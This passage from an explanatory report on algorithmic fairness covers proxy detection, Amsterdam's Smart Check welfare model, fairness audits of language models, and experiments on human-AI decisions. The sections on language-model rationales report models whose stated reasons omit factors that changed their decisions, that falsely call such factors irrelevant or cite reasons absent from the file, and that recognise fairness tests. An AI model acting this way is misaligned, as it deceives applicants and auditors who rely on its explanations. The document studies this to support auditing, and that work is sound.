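P(flagged | group B) / P(flagged | group A) = 60% / 10% = 6

Learning that someone has a flagged postcode multiplies by six the odds that they belong to group B. Sharma shows that a simpler rule, which calls a value a proxy if 95% of the people who have it belong to one group, works badly for small groups. If the group makes up half of all applicants, the value has to be 19 times as common inside the group as outside to count as a proxy. If the group makes up 3%, it has to be about 614 times as common, so the rule would miss most proxies.

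Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, leaves each organisation to decide what ratio is too high, and a lender could choose a lenient limit. The test also checks one input at a time, so it can miss inputs that reveal group membership only in combination.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Sometimes the problem is what the developers trained the model to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

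The algorithm did not use race, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap, the share of Black patients among those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

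The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, mistrust and discrimination by doctors may all contribute. The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so comparing them with actual costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

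An attribution would not have helped much either. For any one patient, it would have listed inputs such as diagnoses, medications and past costs, all of which seem sensible in a health model. It would not have listed the prediction target, because attributions cover only a model's inputs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with medical records, which they could do because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and prediction target. Outside researchers rarely get that access.

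They then trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, moving away from a target based only on cost could reduce the bias by 84%.

A similar problem arises when the target is reasonable but the records are skewed, for instance because police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much this matters on seven datasets. They removed members of disadvantaged groups from the training data, changed some of these groups' favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, and made proxies stronger or weaker, then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than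 researchers commonly assume, while skewed outcomes combined with proxies could do far more. A faithful explanation of such a model would correctly show that the proxy mattered, but a reader could not tell from it that the recorded outcomes were wrong.

### What explanations have exposed

Explanations are much more useful when a model uses a protected attribute directly. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a "Fraud Scorecard" that Dutch cities once used to assess welfare applicants. The scorecard counted gender as a risk factor, which anyone with the list of factors could see. Some proxies are nearly as obvious. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an algorithm in Rotterdam that ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch.

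In at least one case, an explanation led directly to a change. In late 2021, Amsterdam's developers presented Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, to an advisory council of citizens and interest groups. They explained what data the model used and answered questions. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that using year of birth was discriminatory, and the developers removed variables that could lead to discrimination. The council also wanted the city to abandon the model altogether, but the city did not do so at that point.

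If nobody can read the model, running it again with the protected attribute changed will catch direct use, but not proxies.

Attributions can also help to trace a disparity to its source, provided that someone has the group data. Suppose that income and years at the address do not differ between groups A and B. Using all applicants as the baseline, the postcode's average SHAP share in each group is:

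Group A: −30 × (0.1 − 0.2) = +3

Group B: −30 × (0.6 − 0.2) = −12

The attributions for the other inputs average zero in both groups, so the postcode accounts for the whole 15-point gap in average scores. Neither the approval rates nor a single applicant's attribution would have shown this.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a formal test. A model passes if its attributions have the same distribution in every group. Because the attributions add up to the output, a model that passes also gives every group the same distribution of outputs, which is demographic parity. The test can also detect differences in treatment that demographic parity misses, because opposite effects can cancel out in the output.

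### From a diagnosis to a repair

If the lender accepts that the postcode causes the gap, it could delete the postcode, reduce the penalty attached to it, lower the pass mark for everyone, or look for a better measure of whatever risk the postcode stands for. The attribution gives the lender no reason to prefer one of these repairs over the others.

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) describe a "translation gap" between what people want from a system and the technical changes that would achieve it. They argue that most explanation methods provide information about a model without specifying which part of the system to change or who has the authority to change it. For example, a developer might be able to alter the training data, but a loan officer who thinks the model unreasonably penalises applicants for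 their postcode cannot retrain it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Thirteen said they had found it challenging to fit explanations into their workflows, and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Still, 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, though the team cautions that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

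The usual repair for a proxy is to delete it, but Sharma notes that this makes predictions less accurate. Deleting it may not make them fairer either, because a model can often recover the same information from its other inputs. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that removing gender itself from an income dataset left the models' disparate impact almost unchanged. *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (2021) reports that removing important inputs highly correlated with protected attributes did not generally improve fairness.

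The lender could run into this if it fits its weights to past data. Suppose people in flagged postcodes have lived at their address for four years on average and everyone else for nine. Group A then averages 8.5 years and group B averages 6. Under the current formula, the gap in average scores is 20 points, with 15 from the postcode and 5 from years at the address. The lender deletes the postcode and retrains the model, which raises the weight on years from 2 to 6 because years now partly stand in for the postcode. The gap falls only to 15 points, and the refusal letters now give a short time at the address as the reason.

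Deleting an input can make a model less fair. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) gives an artificial example in which two inputs together act as a proxy. Deleting one and retraining the model raised the disparity from 14.0% to 24.8%. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested removing the protected attribute on real data from four policy settings. This reduced the disparities somewhat in two settings, made no difference in the third, and made the models slightly less fair in the fourth, which concerned prisoners' mental health.

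One possible reason is that the same input can mean different things in different groups. Deck and colleagues give the example of university admission tests, which some students can afford to retake. The same score may then predict different results for different groups, but a model without group information has to treat it the same way for everyone. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) argues on theoretical grounds that when a model advises people with biased beliefs, excluding close proxies can increase disparities, because the predictions become less informative about the real differences between groups.

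Sharma suggests adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it. For instance, length of credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age, so a lender could cap it at a certain number of years. Sharma's method learns more complicated adjustments automatically. On synthetic data and one public dataset, it made the inputs less revealing while keeping some of their predictive value. But it adjusts each input separately, so combinations of inputs could still act as proxies.

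A developer could also skip the diagnosis and require equal approval rates. The lender could reach a ratio of 1 by approving 20 more of every 100 applicants in group B, or by refusing 20 more of every 100 in group A. Hilde Weerts, who wrote a report on such methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, told the university newspaper Cursor that there are "a billion ways" to equalize the rates, and that they may not serve the original aim of equality. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she also argues that numbers alone are not enough to decide whether a difference is justified.

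### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made an unusually serious effort to diagnose and repair discrimination in Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications needed a closer look. Investigators could then demand bank statements or visit people's homes. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model designed so that people can see how it reaches its predictions. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs such as assets and previous benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

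They also decided how to measure bias. As Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains, the city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it compared this figure between groups:

people wrongly flagged / all applicants in the group

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship at a rate 30% higher than the rate for Dutch citizens. The rate for people with a non-Western nationality was almost twice that for people with a Western one. The model had no information about nationality, so checking its list of inputs would not have revealed these disparities.

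By a different measure, the model would have looked less fair to Dutch applicants instead. In one set of figures, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But of the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch. As with COMPAS, understanding the model could not settle which measure to use.

To repair the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the rest, they did the opposite. This almost eliminated the gap between the two groups, but Lighthouse Reports found that the disadvantage for full-time parents had grown, which the city had not checked. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register's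 *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the repaired model and found that its bias had reversed. The model wrongly flagged women at a rate 22% higher than the rate for men, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Accounts of its overall performance conflict. According to the city's research site, the model seemed to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at choosing which applications to investigate. The journalists published much more detailed figures, but these came from the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

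Lighthouse Reports had a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas the city's staff normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the threshold for flagging someone was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain, even though the city had shared its code and several versions of a model built to be understood.

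In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

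## Checking the reasons language models give for their own decisions

Smart Check turned 15 inputs into a prediction. A lender could instead give the whole application to a language model and ask it to approve or refuse the loan and explain why. Anyone who knows the method and the baseline can recalculate a SHAP share, but the language model's explanation is just more output from the model that made the decision. The reasons in it don't have to add up to a total, as SHAP shares do, or match what drove the decision.

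*Position* (2026), a paper on testing generative models for fairness, gives a small example in which a model had to guess which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and which was an assistant. The only information it had was that one liked birdwatching and the other did not like travelling. In two runs with the same question, the model gave opposite answers and supported them with opposite claims about the same hobby.

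A language model may not repeat the calculated reasons for a decision accurately, even when it is given them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a case in which a language model was asked to summarise SHAP and LIME results for a borrower with a predicted 94% chance of default. The summary left out the loan amount, which mattered about three times as much as any other input. Of the four claims that could be checked against the results, three reversed the direction of an input's effect. For instance, the summary listed the borrower's income as raising the risk when it lowered it.

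Research on unfaithful rationales largely goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They put a hint in a question to push a model towards a particular answer, then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. They argued that such reasoning is systematically unfaithful, according to Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work in which models trained to reason at length wrote that they saw no hint, even though one had changed their answers.

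### Factors that change decisions but go unmentioned

Loan applications contain names, addresses and other personal details rather than planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such details that change a model's decisions without appearing among the reasons it gives. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

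The method is almost entirely automatic:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes concepts that might affect a decision, such as gender, religion or formal writing.
2. It produces two versions of each application that should differ only in one concept. Another model discards concepts whose versions differ in other ways too, which removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
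4. A statistical test checks whether the concept shifts decisions in one direction.
5. Another model reads the reasoning behind the decisions that changed and records whether it cites the concept.

The test in step 4 is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two decisions differ, known as flips. If a concept has no effect, flips should go in each direction about equally often. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the usual form of the test calculates:

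χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a large value. Testing many concepts would still produce false alarms, because about five in every 100 irrelevant concepts would pass at the usual 5% level. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% threshold by the number of concepts tested.

They counted a concept as an "unverbalized bias" if it passed this test and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. The choice of 30% made little difference, because the reasoning cited most concepts either very often or very rarely. Only repeating a fact from the application did not count as citing it, but calling the fact irrelevant did.

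In the loan task, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 more approvals across the 2,500 applications. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern in one and said that creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. Anyone who read only one of these rationales would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

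Arcuschin and colleagues counted 22 gender effects, which all favoured women, and 21 effects of race or ethnicity, which all favoured minorities. Some of these effects overlap because they came from concepts that tested the same thing in different ways, such as by changing a first name or a pronoun. Most were between 2 and 6 points, and about a third had confidence intervals that included zero. The two Gemma models also approved loans 3 to 5 points more often when the application was formal or showed good English. This could well disadvantage immigrants, even though neither formality nor good English is a protected attribute.

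Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions, not proven unfairness. Some of the unmentioned factors might be legitimate. The direction of an effect could also partly reflect other features of the applications, such as women's names appearing more often alongside certain occupations.

To test the method, researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain concepts, either secretly or openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

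The method handles denials less well. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and in the loan task it sometimes noted demographic details and called them irrelevant. If such a detail did affect the decision, the method would still count it as mentioned, even though the rationale called it irrelevant. Auditors should count these false denials separately, because they are arguably worse than omissions.

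### Résumés and mortgages

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had already found that race and gender affected models' hiring decisions without the models mentioning it. They gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, along with instructions not to discriminate. Simple tests showed almost no gap between groups. Adding realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates.

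In one of these tests, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signs of race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the same model cited religion in 12.4% of flipped decisions, so how much a rationale leaves out seems to depend on the task and the attribute.

There is also fairly direct evidence that race and gender caused the gaps. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns of internal activity that represent race and gender in four models that anyone can download and inspect. Neutralising these patterns cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points. This also worked when the only sign of race was a college affiliation, such as Morehouse College, which would usually stay on a résumé after the name was removed.

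But language models do not always favour minorities. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four older, small open models on mortgage decisions. It used 8,373 real applications from mostly Black, Hispanic or heavily Asian neighbourhoods, and a second version of each with data from a mostly White neighbourhood with similar relative income. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood versions more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones.

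The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in refusals but a large one in its reasons. Among New York applications that it refused in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 2.56 when it was White. It chose "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the Hispanic versions and 7.7% of the White versions. An auditor who read the reasons only for decisions that differed between versions would miss this gap.

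Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. A model adapted for finance cited credit history for 52.6% of the refused applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, and for 45.9% of the same applications with a White neighbourhood, although the applications contained no credit history. A reviewer can catch this error by checking the applicant's file, without a statistical test.

The models were also not given credit scores or other facts that real underwriters use, which may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues used an unfamiliar prompt format as well, so the figures may not carry over to a deployed system.

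### Whether asking for reasons changes the decision

Requiring a model to give reasons may make its decisions fairer, though the effect can depend on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that gaps of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Broader tests in 2026 found no consistent benefit from making models explain their decisions first. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore, using languages and hobbies to signal ethnicity and gender. When the models had to write a two- or three-sentence explanation first, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in head-to-head comparisons. Some models improved and others got worse, and no test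 for an overall direction was statistically significant.

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, asked five open models questions about gender where the right answer was that there was no way to tell. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama3-8B's share of right answers from 43% to 76% on one set of questions, but lowered QwQ's from 85% to 68% on another.

In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models to predict income, reoffending or credit default for 41,404 pairs of profiles that differed only in sex or race. The models gave the two profiles different answers in 688 pairs without written reasoning and in 3,576 pairs with it. Yet the gaps between groups changed by no more than 3.5 points, growing in some tests and shrinking in others. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a group average,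 so a lender that checked only demographic parity could miss thousands of decisions that changed with sex or race.

It is less clear that these decisions flipped because of sex or race in particular. The models' settings ruled out random variation between runs, but a small, irrelevant edit might also change a long chain of reasoning enough to flip the decision. To tell the difference, an auditor needs to know how often such edits flip decisions.

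### Newer models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested models from 2025, and audits of newer models have found much less bias in decisions, at least when names or short statements signal the group. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed an effect after correction for multiple tests.

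*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 CVs and found no statistically significant effects of gender, ethnicity or origin on scores or rankings. It also ran unchanged CVs through each model seven times. On average, about 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual five-person shortlists were missing from the shortlist in any one run, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol. With that much variation, one changed decision is poor evidence of bias, and a real effect could easily go unnoticed.

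Both studies looked only at decisions, and Vohra and Ravikiran turned off the models' reasoning where they could. The two studies' results are encouraging about those decisions but don't show whether the newer models give more faithful reasons.

### An audit with paired inputs

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads applications and writes the refusal letters. An auditor who can submit test applications could proceed as follows:

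1. Use the same model version, settings and full instructions as the lender does, because details such as a rule about selectivity can change the result.
2. List the attributes to test in advance, including protected attributes and suspected proxies. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) recommends testing some factors regardless of what the model reports, since otherwise leaving a factor out of the rationale could be a way to avoid scrutiny.
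3. Make two versions of each application that differ in one attribute. Make some control pairs too, which differ only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby.
4. Run every version several times and record the most common decision.
5. Count the flips in each direction, apply McNemar's test and correct for the number of attributes. Compare the result with the control pairs.
6. Read the two rationales for each flip side by side and count how many pairs cite the attribute. Record false denials separately.
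7. Read a sample of pairs where the model refused both versions, and check each stated reason against the application.

For example, the auditor tests 40 attributes on 1,000 applications each. For the postcode, the model refuses 50 applicants only when the postcode is flagged and 20 only when it is not. The flagged postcode therefore lowers the approval rate by 3 percentage points, and the test gives:

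χ² = (50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 12.9

The probability of a result at least this extreme by chance is about 0.0003, below the corrected limit of 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. If the flips had been 35 and 20, the probability would have been about 0.04, and the result would pass if the postcode were the only attribute tested, but not when 40 are tested.

If the postcode appears in the rationales for 6 of the 70 flipped pairs, or about 9%, the auditor can tell the lender that the postcode changes decisions but rarely appears in the lender's letters. This is stronger evidence than a suspicious letter, and the auditor can gather it without seeing inside the model.

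Testing only for ethnic group would miss proxies such as postcode. According to *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), changing an applicant's race while keeping the postcode can create a profile that few real people have. The paper instead compares applicants with similar people from the other group, but they may still differ in other ways that matter.

### What the audit can miss

An audit like this detects only the effects of the attributes it tests, and it can miss attributes that matter only in combination. It also doesn't show what drove the decisions that stayed the same, or whether a shift is unfair. It can't replace counting real approvals by group, because the test applications may look nothing like real ones.

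A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a set of near-identical applications was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. With applications of varying quality, they gave that answer only 2% of the time. Hiding the pairs among ordinary applications therefore seems worthwhile.

Yes-or-no decisions can also hide some differences. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that tests with fixed answer choices miss failures that appear only in open-ended responses. For example, a lender's model might approve two applicants equally often but write one of them a colder letter.

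Finally, a model can have underlying associations even when its outputs are equal. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that gender, race and socioeconomic status affected how several open models internally represented a user's expertise, even where tests of behaviour found no gap. Artificially changing these representations could change the models' answers. This does not prove that the associations would affect a real decision, but it is a reason to repeat the audit when the lender changes its prompt.

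### The case for reading rationales anyway

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rationale is not unfaithful just because it omits a factor. Any short account of a complicated calculation has to leave something out, so the rationale may be incomplete instead. They gave three small models hints and looked at cases where the answer changed but the reasoning did not mention the hint. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer again in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In those cases the reasoning contributed to the answer, even though it left out the hint.

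They also found that asking repeatedly could help. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. An auditor could likewise ask for several rationales for one decision, although a refused applicant normally gets only one letter. The evidence is still limited. It comes mostly from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

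Rationales can also reflect a model's training. After Nguyen and colleagues trained three small models on examples that broke norms of fairness, the models' rationales in moral dilemmas shifted from safety towards self-interest. An auditor who noticed such a shift would have reason to examine the training data, even if the rationales did not describe how the models reached their decisions.

In lending, the most useful rationales are probably the incriminating ones. A lender can easily search all its rationales for references to religion, and a single refusal that gives religion as a reason is enough to justify an investigation. Finding no such refusal is much weaker evidence that religion had no influence, because in the religion case the search would have missed about seven out of every eight decisions that religion changed.

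## Testing whether people decide more fairly when they see explanations

Even an explanation that shows a model is unfair makes no difference unless someone acts on it. In many organisations that person is an employee who sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. Lenders, and sometimes lawmakers, count on this employee to catch the model's mistakes.

Suppose a loan officer at the invented lender sees the applicant's score of 40 and an attribution that gives the postcode −24. The officer might conclude that the model is fair because ethnicity isn't on the list, or might realise that the postcode works against group B. But the officer could notice the problem and still refuse the loan, or miss it and approve the loan for another reason. So it matters whether a study measured how fair people felt a system was, whether they noticed unfairness, or whether their decisions became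 fairer. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) point out in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that earlier research had mostly measured feelings about fairness.

### Judging whether a model is fair

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 people online to rate the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. The predictions came from a simple model trained on COMPAS data, with race as one of its inputs. Some participants saw a version trained on adjusted data, which gave race almost no weight. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

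- how much weight the model gives each input
- how often people in each category, such as an age group, had the predicted outcome
- which changes to the defendant's details would have changed the prediction
- how many similar defendants had the predicted outcome

People rated the adjusted model as fairer and gave lower ratings to predictions that would have been different if only the defendant's race had changed. The third style, a counterfactual explanation, made these cases stand out most, because participants could read in it that the model would have made a different prediction for a white defendant. But only people who already thought it unfair to use race gave lower ratings as a result. About a third of the participants thought using race was fair or had no strong view, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one.

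People who already trusted machine learning became even more confident in the predictions when the explanation covered the whole model. But the participants only rated the model and never used it to make decisions, so the study cannot show whether people who spot discrimination go on to correct it.

### Loan decisions with a biased model

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, using a task much like the loan officer's. They showed 350 people in the United States profiles of borrowers from Prosper, a website for small loans, along with a model's predictions, and asked them to judge whether each borrower would repay on time.

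The team made the model biased on purpose. They gave each borrower an invented gender, so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men in the data had repaid on time, and trained the model on this data. One version of the model used gender directly, and the other used the borrower's university, a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Out of every ten borrowers a participant saw, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men, so the women's rate was 0.67 times the men's.

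Three of the six groups of participants saw a chart of how much each input raised or lowered the prediction, and the other three saw only the prediction. In each set of three, one group worked with the gender model and two with the university model.

After judging ten borrowers, all participants learned that the model had favoured men and that the approval rate for women should be at least 80% of the rate for men. In each set, one of the two university groups also learned which universities were mostly female, while the other received only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more borrowers.

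The table shows the change in people's ratings of the model's fairness, on a five-point scale, and in the ratio of women's to men's approval rates in their own decisions. For the university model, "disclosure" here means disclosing both the bias and the link between universities and gender. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Comparison | Gender model: fairness rating | Gender model: approval ratio | University model: fairness rating | University model: approval ratio |
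|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations vs no explanations | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| After vs before disclosure, without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| After vs before disclosure, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Explanations and disclosure vs neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.46* | +0.03 |

Explanations helped people notice that the gender model was unfair, but their decisions became less fair. They approved women 13 percentage points less often than people who saw no explanations, while approvals of men didn't change significantly. With the university model, explanations didn't help people notice the bias, and approvals of women fell by 7 points.

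Disclosure helped most when people also saw explanations of the university model. Telling people only about the bias raised the approval ratio by 0.10, and adding the facts about universities brought the gain to 0.16. But people who had both explanations and disclosure made decisions about as equal as people who had neither (last row of the table), so disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two to help people notice a proxy, but not to make decisions fairer.

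Even the gain from disclosure is somewhat uncertain. Everyone received some disclosure halfway through, so there was no comparison group to measure how much people would have changed with practice alone. The disclosure also included a ratio to aim for, and some people may simply have followed that instruction.

Explanations raised accuracy by 4 points with the gender model and 2 points with the university model, so a lender that checked only accuracy would have reached the opposite conclusion about them. The team had made women less likely to repay in this data, which meant that agreeing with the biased model produced more correct predictions. A real lender could face the same conflict between accuracy and fairness if past discrimination has left one group with a worse repayment record.

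In every condition, though, participants corrected some of the model's bias, making decisions that were more equal than its predictions. They corrected less when they saw explanations without any disclosure.

### Overruling the right recommendations

A loan officer who distrusts the model still has to know which of its recommendations to overrule. Schoeffer and colleagues studied this problem with 600 people, who read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. A model recommended an answer for each biography and was right about eight and wrong about six. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors, so every mistake matched a gender stereotype.

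A third of the participants saw no explanations. For another third, LIME highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". For the rest, it highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from two models, but the researchers picked biographies on which both gave the same advice, so any difference between the groups came from the explanations.

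Neither kind of explanation made people significantly more or less accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with explanations showing job-related words, and 58.0% with explanations showing gendered words. People who saw gendered words rated the model much less fair (2.54 out of 5) than people who saw job-related words did (3.53). According to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, they were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule it.

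Schoeffer and colleagues call overruling a wrong recommendation a corrective override and overruling a right one a detrimental override. Among people who saw gendered words, those who thought the model less fair made more overrides of both kinds, in about the same proportion, so distrust made people overrule the model more often without making them better at choosing when. Across both explanation groups, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings overruled 52% of recommendations on average, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest.

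Still, explanations with gendered words made one measure of fairness look much better. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the male ones. Explanations with gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7, because people made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. Explanations with job-related words widened the gap, although the recommendations were identical.

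The lender's figures show how this can happen. The lender refuses 192 of the 800 applicants in group A and 88 of the 200 in group B. Suppose half of those 88 would have repaid, and a loan officer worried about bias approves 40 of them at random. The refusal rate is now 24% in both groups, which satisfies demographic parity. But on average the officer has approved 20 people who will repay and 20 who will default, and has still refused 24 who would have repaid. Someone who looked only at approval rates would think the officer had learned to spot the model's mistakes.

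Women benefited when people overruled the model more often, because the model's mistakes about professors had hurt women. If a model's use of a protected attribute helps a disadvantaged group, overruling it whenever the attribute appears could make the outcome worse.

### Whether people keep the model's bias

In the experiments so far, people always made their decisions with the model present. Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, also tested how people decided after the model was removed. They analysed the decisions of 459 people who acted as travel agents and bid on Airbnb listings in New York. The participants saw each host's race and earned more for lower bids, as long as the bid was at least the host's real price.

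One group had no AI. The other four saw a price prediction from a model with either high or low racial bias, with or without a SHAP explanation. Each participant made ten bids in their assigned group and then ten more without AI. The researchers divided each bid by the client's budget and subtracted the average for White hosts from the average for Black hosts, so a negative number means Black hosts received lower bids.

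The median difference in bids was −0.004 with the low-bias model and −0.082 with the high-bias model. Explanations made bids less equal, moving the median difference from −0.011 to −0.023. Each participant also bid on two very similar listings, one with a Black host and one with a White host. For these pairs, the median difference was zero without explanations and −0.036 with them, or about 7 dollars less for the Black host if the client's budget was 200 dollars.

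The study also measured how strongly the model influenced each bid:

Influence = (participant's bid − average bid without AI) / (AI's price − average bid without AI)

If people without AI bid 150 dollars on average and the model predicts 130, a participant who bids 140 has moved halfway toward the prediction, so the influence is 0.5. When the high-bias model suggested a price below what people would otherwise have bid, it influenced bids to Black hosts more than bids to White hosts. With the low-bias model, there was almost no difference. So part of the unfairness came from bias in the advice, and part came from people following low suggestions more closely for Black hosts.

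Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between the five groups after the model was removed. Goyal and colleagues wrongly describe the study as showing that the unfairness continued. The result is mildly reassuring about short exposure, but participants had made only ten bids with the model and had not yet learned which bids succeeded. A loan officer who works with a model for years, and sees which loans go bad, has far more opportunity to learn from it.

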